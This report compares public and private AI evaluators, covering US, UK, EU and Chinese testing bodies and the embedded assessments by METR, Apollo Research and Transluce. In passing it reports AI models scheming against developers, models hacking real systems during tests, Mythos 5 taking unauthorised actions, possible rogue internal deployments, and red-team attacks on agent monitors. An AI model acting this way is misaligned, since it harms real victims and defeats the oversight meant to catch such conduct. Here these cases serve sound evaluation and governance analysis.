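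NIST can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. It lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. A tester with a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment as often as necessary, and the developer can't withdraw access. A university with enough computers could do the same work on these models.

During 2026 the centre lost much of its leadership and independence:

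- In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people partly attributed the decision to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer.
- In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.
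- In June officials told the centre to stop publishing reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while agencies carried out a new executive order.
- Burns's successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST became acting director and still held both jobs in November.
- In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House.

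Members of both parties asked about the reports. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August about the lack of a permanent leader and the end of publications on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The halt was partial. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August, and a document on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. A government that can choose which results to publish can give a misleading picture, for instance by publishing the weaknesses of foreign models and withholding those of American ones.

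### Two readings of the move to the White House

In November, ABC News reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who did not want their names published.

Critics fear that political appointees will interfere in decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might change or hide findings to please technology companies. Events earlier in the year make this concern reasonable. An official who has seen one director lose the job in four days may also avoid an unwelcome conclusion even if no one orders it.

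Others think the move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A test result is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the White House can get several departments to act. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions about AI. The three officials would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had already invited to help manage the centre.

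Both readings could be right, because the centre could gain influence over policy and lose control over its own conclusions. The evidence so far supports the critics on independence, but there is little evidence about influence. It would help to know whether the centre's budget grows, whether it resumes publishing results for American models, and whether its scientists can sign a report that contradicts the administration's policy.

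The official's explanation also gives some reason to doubt that a single agency makes coordination easier. The United States already had one small centre for AI testing, and the centre still had trouble coordinating with the rest of the government.

### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, divided responsibility further. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The testing arrangement works as follows:

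1. Agencies develop a secret set of benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Other officials advise.
3. A developer can volunteer a covered model for government testing for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids.
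4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can repair their systems.

The Treasury, the NSA and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity had to design this arrangement within 60 days. NIST had only an advisory role, through the Commerce Department. The order also stated that nothing in this part authorised requiring a licence to release AI models.

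Involving the NSA makes sense because its staff can use classified knowledge of real attacks, and because publishing the benchmark questions would help attackers and developers who wanted a high score. But the order covers only cyber abilities, and a model that is harmless to computer networks could still give dangerous help with a biological weapon or bad advice to patients.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short. Agencies have to do the work with existing funds. Gathering sensitive information about models on federal computers also creates a target for hackers. A larger budget can reduce this risk of centralisation but not remove it.

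The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Keeping test questions secret has a clear purpose, but it is much harder to see why the public should not know who has to be tested, how long a test may last or which official makes the decision.

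### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out a licence, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that were already on sale. Anthropic could not reliably check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

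The department sent Anthropic a letter under a power to tell an individual company that it needs an export licence. Just Security explains that such letters usually concern particular buyers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and that the government doesn't make them public. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering any foreign national anywhere, including people living in the United States. Lawfare, a legal publication, says that the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

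About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those organisations, according to Tech Policy Press. Conner writes that both models fully returned on 1 July.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the end of June, saying the government had asked it to do so. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to compulsory approval, because a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic can't safely refuse a request. The group opposes much of what the administration does, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic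 crackdown* (2026) raises the concern that foreign customers will avoid building on American AI if the government can switch it off without warning.

The episode involved the last of the six testing functions, which is acting on a failure. The government could act within a day, which would be valuable if a model were already helping attackers. But it had not published a standard for judging when a model is dangerous or when it no longer is. Without a standard like the one for drug approval, Anthropic's competitors could not know which test results might lead to the same treatment, and outsiders could not tell whether the evidence justified the order.

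The sequence of events fits the Center for American Progress's account, although the order stated the opposite. It doesn't show that licensing is a bad idea. An open licensing system with deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would have given developers much more certainty than a voluntary scheme backed by an unpublished threat.

### The Slaughter decision and independence

Congress has often tried to protect agencies from political pressure by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court largely ended this practice in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court held that such protection is unconstitutional for heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the six-to-three ruling overturned a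 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that members of at least eight agencies had challenged their dismissals in court.

On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence in a separate case, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). A new AI agency would probably struggle to use this exception, because the Court in 2025 had called the central bank "uniquely structured", a description that is hard to apply to a body that licenses software.

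The ruling did not change CAISI's position, because its director was a Commerce Department official who never had protection from dismissal. It matters more for proposals to create an independent AI agency, because Congress can no longer guarantee that the agency's leaders will be protected from a president who wants to dismiss them over an unwelcome decision. A body that only tests models and publishes results might not exercise executive power in the Court's sense, but that remains uncertain.

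A regulator can work even if its head has no protection from dismissal. Presidents could always dismiss the heads of the FDA and NHTSA, yet both agencies built long records of testing and enforcement. Other protections include a duty to publish results by a fixed date, multi-year funding, and career scientists whom a new minister can't easily replace. The duty to publish probably matters most, since Harvey Wiley kept his job for years while his superiors held back his reports.

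The ruling also strengthens the case for evaluators outside the government. If a president can control every federal tester, a second federal agency adds less protection than a university or a foreign institute with its own access to the model. Officials can still cut an outside group's funding or ask developers not to cooperate with it, as the British institute found.

### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives its central regulator, the European Commission, powers that the British and American bodies lack. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is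 higher.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how they work. The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but developers of the most capable models must run their own evaluations, including adversarial tests, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

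Developers run tests and the EU's AI Office checks them, much as drug companies and regulators divide the work. The office still needs people who can tell whether a developer ran a test properly. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on policy, law or support for European companies.

The Commission has difficulty recruiting technical specialists because it hires many of them on the same pay grades as its other contract staff. Pay for a junior specialist starts at roughly €4,000 to €5,000 a month before allowances. The lowest technical salary in the British institute's 2025 job adverts was £65,000 a year, or about £5,400 a month, and the highest was more than twice that.

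The Commission has tried to fill the gap with contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work, divided mainly by type of risk: chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, manipulation and wider effects on society. One part covered software for testing AI agents. Contractors can bring skills the AI Office can't hire at its own pay rates, but some may also work for the developers they test. The Gujarat trial suggests that central payment and random re-checks could limit this conflict of interest, and the Commission is well placed to arrange both.

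The EU has centralised legal authority more than testing. It could send a specialist team to examine a model even if the developer objected, but it will gain much less from that right if it lacks people who can interpret the team's report.

### China: one standard, many testers

China's main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. Companies usually apply through the Cyberspace Administration's provincial offices. Hundreds of services have registered.

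*TC260-003*, a technical document from 2024, set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on it. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. A company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, then check the model's answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

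The company can run these tests itself or hire a laboratory. The central body supplies a written method, a pass mark and a legal reason to test, without employing most of the testers. But companies can write their own questions, so a company that chooses easy ones may score better than one with a safer model. A shared, secret set of questions would make the results easier to compare. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also question the models directly, which gives them some check on the companies' reports.

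The standard's first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. It contains much less about whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or could escape human control. State-backed laboratories, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, have tested for such dangers separately. A government that makes everyone measure the same thing can require them to measure political obedience as easily as safety.

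### What happens after release

After three years, there is limited evidence for the Poison Squad argument that a large public body should be well placed to run long studies. The British trends report tracks many models over time, but it measures what each model can do in a test, not effects on the same users over several years. Researchers at the institute have also run a trial in which about 3,500 people talked to chatbots, some over four weeks. That is long enough to detect early signs of attachment, but not the effects of years of use.

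The institute may have had little choice, because urgent tests before each release take up the staff who might have designed a longer study. A separate team with its own budget, either inside the institute or at a university, would protect longer studies.

Post-deployment monitoring is also at an early stage. The British institute tests models after release and compares them with earlier ones, which can show that an update has weakened a safeguard but not how often users are harmed. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. China's interim measures require companies to deal with illegal content, report it and give users a way to complain. In the United States, Trump's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

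Like voluntary reports of drug side effects, these reports can't show how common a problem is. A security report may also leave out harm that involves no hacking, such as dangerous medical advice. None of the four systems has yet produced a public record comparable to the American database of fatal crashes, and this is one of the clearer gaps a central body could fill.

### Too little money or too much control?

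More money would solve some of the American centre's problems. If six developers release 36 models a year and a broad set of agent benchmarks costs $40,000 per model, the total is $1.44 million, about a seventh of the centre's budget and less than 2% of the British institute's. Expert red-teaming costs much more. At $200,000 a person, the 30 to 300 full-time staff estimated earlier for 36 models would cost $6 million to $60 million a year. The British institute could afford the whole range, but the American centre could afford only the bottom of it, with little left for anything else.

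FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources. A tenfold budget increase would not solve its other problems.

| Problem | Would more money help? | Would a second evaluator help? |
|---|---|---|
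| The US centre has too few testers | Yes | Only with its own staff and funding |
| Officials stop the centre's reports | No | Yes, if it can publish without their permission |
| A director loses the job after a few days | No | Yes, because its work can continue |
| Britain loses early access to models | No | Only if the developer still gives it access |
| EU pay is too low to attract specialists | Yes, if staff rules allow higher pay | Partly, through contracts |
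| Testers get only a few days before release | Partly, by running more tests at once | Partly, if the two divide the work |

Britain and the United States both placed their testers inside an ordinary government department and gave them no power over developers. The British institute kept publishing while the American centre largely stopped, so centralisation doesn't always end public reporting. In the United States, however, it allowed a few officials to interrupt most of the government's public reporting on AI models with one instruction. The difference in funding can't explain that instruction, since the centre already had reports to publish.

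## Private AI evaluators in operation

Private evaluators depend on developers, who decide whether an outside group may see an unreleased model and can usually end the arrangement when they like. The evaluators don't work for a minister, so no official can stop their reports with one instruction.

The best-known group is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. METR lists 25 technical staff, plus operations and policy staff. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies let it use their models for free. Some of its income is public, since the British institute is one of its donors and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice.

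According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to the organisation in the six months to August 2026. That is close to the British institute's yearly budget and about seven times the American centre's, although the donors may spread the money over several years.

The other evaluators have different specialities:

- Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. In 2024 it found that several of six leading models could do this when testers strongly pushed them towards a goal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists a July 2026 assessment of deception and sabotage by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
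- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. It also investigates incidents and studies child safety and manipulation.
- Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.
- SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture both evaluate for Anthropic.

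Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. Outside testers examined GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

### What outside assessments lacked in January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of the leading developers relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. When developers shared more, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw.

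Few standards set out how developers and evaluators should work together. Developers could strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and outcome. Readers often couldn't tell what conditions a test was run under, or whether anyone had softened or withheld a bad result. Results could also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

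Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

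Under one proposal, private firms and nonprofits would do most of the auditing of AI developers. The proposal is based on the view that developers can't credibly check themselves and that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the work. A nonprofit modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms would oversee the auditors. Government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

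The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a larger role for private auditors. But they also ask for rules that would restrict such groups. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. The contributors' doubts about government capacity apply more to the American centre than to the British institute.

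### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

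The first reason became more persuasive in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

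This is more than the British institute or the American centre normally gets. An embedded evaluator could have both inside knowledge and independence, provided the terms protect them. No single group had both in the 737 MAX case.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's arrangement began publicly on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. SecureBio, Accenture and any later evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

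OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later. The table compares the five arrangements, using the terms that the organisations announced or that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
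| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; special rule for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |
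| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, test records and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that show up inside models during training | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI sets most of the boundaries. It agreed on a topic with each assessor and selected much of the material. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Each Transluce staff member also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

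Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for only four months, and Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December. Both call their work a pilot, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the records, it can publish the finding. If it doesn't, and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the use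 of evidence that employees remember but no record shows.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object to other restrictions on contact with staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

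If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. No court or regulator settles the dispute. Transluce's remaining option is to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions.

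That right matters because a reader who knows that an evaluator asked for records and didn't get them will treat a reassuring conclusion with more caution. But it works only if customers, journalists or governments care enough to put pressure on the company. Under the Gujarat reform, by contrast, the plants had to accept the auditor, and a regulator could act on the results.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

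METR's October 2026 review of one part of Anthropic's August risk report shows what a private evaluator can do with limited access. METR assessed whether Anthropic was right that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has several layers:

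1. The models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harmful things in secret.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model in every setting, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations should also do little harm.
5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of the earlier claims turned out to be wrong.

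The last layer is weaker for some dangers than for others. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in every setting without anyone knowing. For that danger, the case depends mostly on the first and third claims.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they started it before METR had its embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made small changes but kept its conclusions.

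Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

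The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement itself. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, the conclusion could become wrong as soon as a more capable model arrives. A yes-or-no certificate would have left out that reason, and Anthropic's customers might have assumed that the safeguards were working well.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the available methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. They could find a bad inference in Anthropic's report, but they couldn't read a transcript that Anthropic had left out or discover a failure in a test that nobody had run. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A second reviewer with the same document would have had the same two limits, so deeper access would probably have been more useful than another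 reading.

On Brundage and colleagues' scale, a review of a single company document fits AAL-1 at best. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2.

### More access and more redaction

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about another danger more than once. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because METR's own tests and the public record since the model's release supported it.

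METR had much better access for its next assessment, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

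METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. One calculation gave 1.9, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speedup.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it added that it might plausibly have passed that factor. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's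 early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

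Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review based on a single document, but it removed a great deal from the review based on weeks inside the company. This is probably hard to avoid, since the most useful evidence is often the most commercially sensitive. But it means the public has to rely more on the evaluator's judgement when the evaluator has deeper access. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator or a government institute see the full version and say whether it supports the conclusions.

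### Friends, offices and shared assumptions

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to meet the independence rules for accountants, which treat a close personal relationship with the audited firm as a conflict.

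Some evaluators have also worked at AI companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at the companies that build those models, so a strict ban on such links would exclude much of the available expertise.

METR's record is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, found a mistake in the company's survey, and contradicted the tone of the company's public report. METR also refuses company money, which was the main cause of leniency in Gujarat and New York.

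Still, METR agreed with the developers in all three of its 2026 reviews described here that the risk was low. It may have been right each time, or it may share the developers' assumptions and so find their conclusions natural even when it questions their reasoning. Outsiders can't tell which from the reports alone. A team from another field, such as nuclear safety or fraud investigation, could review the same confidential evidence and show whether METR's background affects its judgement.

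Gyges also says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. The second point seems to refute Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank supervisor represents a public authority with legal powers, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators will make evaluation on developers' terms seem normal and limit it to the questions developers care about.

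### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and how openly it can report. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

METR and Transluce do well on independence because neither takes payment from the company it examines. Goodfire is much less independent. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Its research may be excellent, but it is not an independent check in the same sense as METR's.

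Evaluators have the best access at Anthropic. Those assessing OpenAI see material that outsiders normally can't, but OpenAI chose much of it and can refuse requests for more. Transluce can at least reduce the effect of these limits by publishing any refusals.

None of the arrangements allows the evaluator to publish everything relevant. The right to disclose that redactions affected a conclusion protects readers from a misleading report but doesn't give them the missing evidence. The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models is more troubling, because the danger a model poses inside the company before release was one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators. Transluce can report such a problem to the Safety and Security Committee but not to the public.

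A regulator could still use AEF-1 by requiring every published evaluation to state whether it met each condition. Buyers could then compare reports without reading the contracts.

### Resources, coordination and methods

Donors have given METR funding on the scale of a government institute's, which weakens the claim that only a public agency can pay for serious testing. Hiring enough staff is harder. METR has 25 technical staff, who also do research, while the earlier estimate for expert red-teaming started at 30 people. Donors can also lose interest, whereas a compulsory fee would continue.

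METR has also shown that a private group can organise work across competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), though METR needed their approval for what it disclosed. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

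Nobody is responsible for covering every danger. All four of OpenAI's assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none covers bad medical advice or users who grow attached to a chatbot. The overlap between METR and Apollo Research may at least provide a second check on misbehaving models.

Private evaluators have made the least progress on standard methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. A public agency would face the same problems, which are a reason to publish more raw evidence so that many researchers can develop methods.

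The most distinctive findings from private evaluators concern the AI companies as well as their models. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. The British institute's published work had largely left out tests of this kind. Each test took only three to six weeks of one person's time.

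Preparing for outside scrutiny can turn up problems before the evaluator starts work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that company staff searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

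All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. One evaluator's mistake therefore affected real victims several times. A developer that relies on a single supplier of tests takes the same risk as a government that relies on a single agency.

The British institute found a related problem in its own tests. It deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests. Public and private testers both need somebody to check their safety procedures. METR, a private tester, also had two security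 incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

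## Joint tests and shared tools across institutes

Two evaluators can check each other's work only if their results are comparable. A single agency can get comparable results by running every test itself, but separate bodies have to agree on how to test. An international network of government AI institutes has practised this in three joint exercises, where several institutes tested the same models under a shared protocol. The table's entries for who led each exercise and who ran the models follow the record that Adan and colleagues compiled from the published reports.

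| | First, late 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking; a separate cyber part | 156 agent tasks on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
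| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leak tasks |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cyber | Singapore; UK for cyber |
| Who ran the models | The three leads | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia; UK for cyber | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for cyber |

### One model, three scores

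The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a test in which three institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the same school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams also used the same examples, but the American team measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporean team measured 89.9%.

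The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final number from the text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with the British score of 94.8%.

The correction required staff who met weekly and were willing to show each other their code, but it didn't require an order from a higher authority. The original error was large enough to matter, because under a 90% pass mark, like the one in China's standard, the model would have failed Singapore's first test and comfortably passed the corrected one.

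Debugging could not remove the differences in scores on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, because the teams had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British institute used basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute let the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. Each score was a fair measurement of the model under those conditions. A single agency might have published only one of them, and readers would not have known how much it depended on the prompt.

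### Translating and judging the answers

The second exercise tested whether models handle harmful requests as safely in other languages as in English. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the institutes divided the translation and the checking of answers according to the languages their staff knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe several ways in which translation changed what a prompt tested:

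- One prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent.
- Another prompt asked for a translation of "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version misspelled it as "Helo", and the model refused because that is not an English word.
- A request to break the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a request to break the law for the Canadian team, because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired.

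A tester who looked only at the scores could have mistaken any of these for a difference in the model's safety. Native speakers noticed them, which is a good reason to involve institutes from several countries even if only one runs the software.

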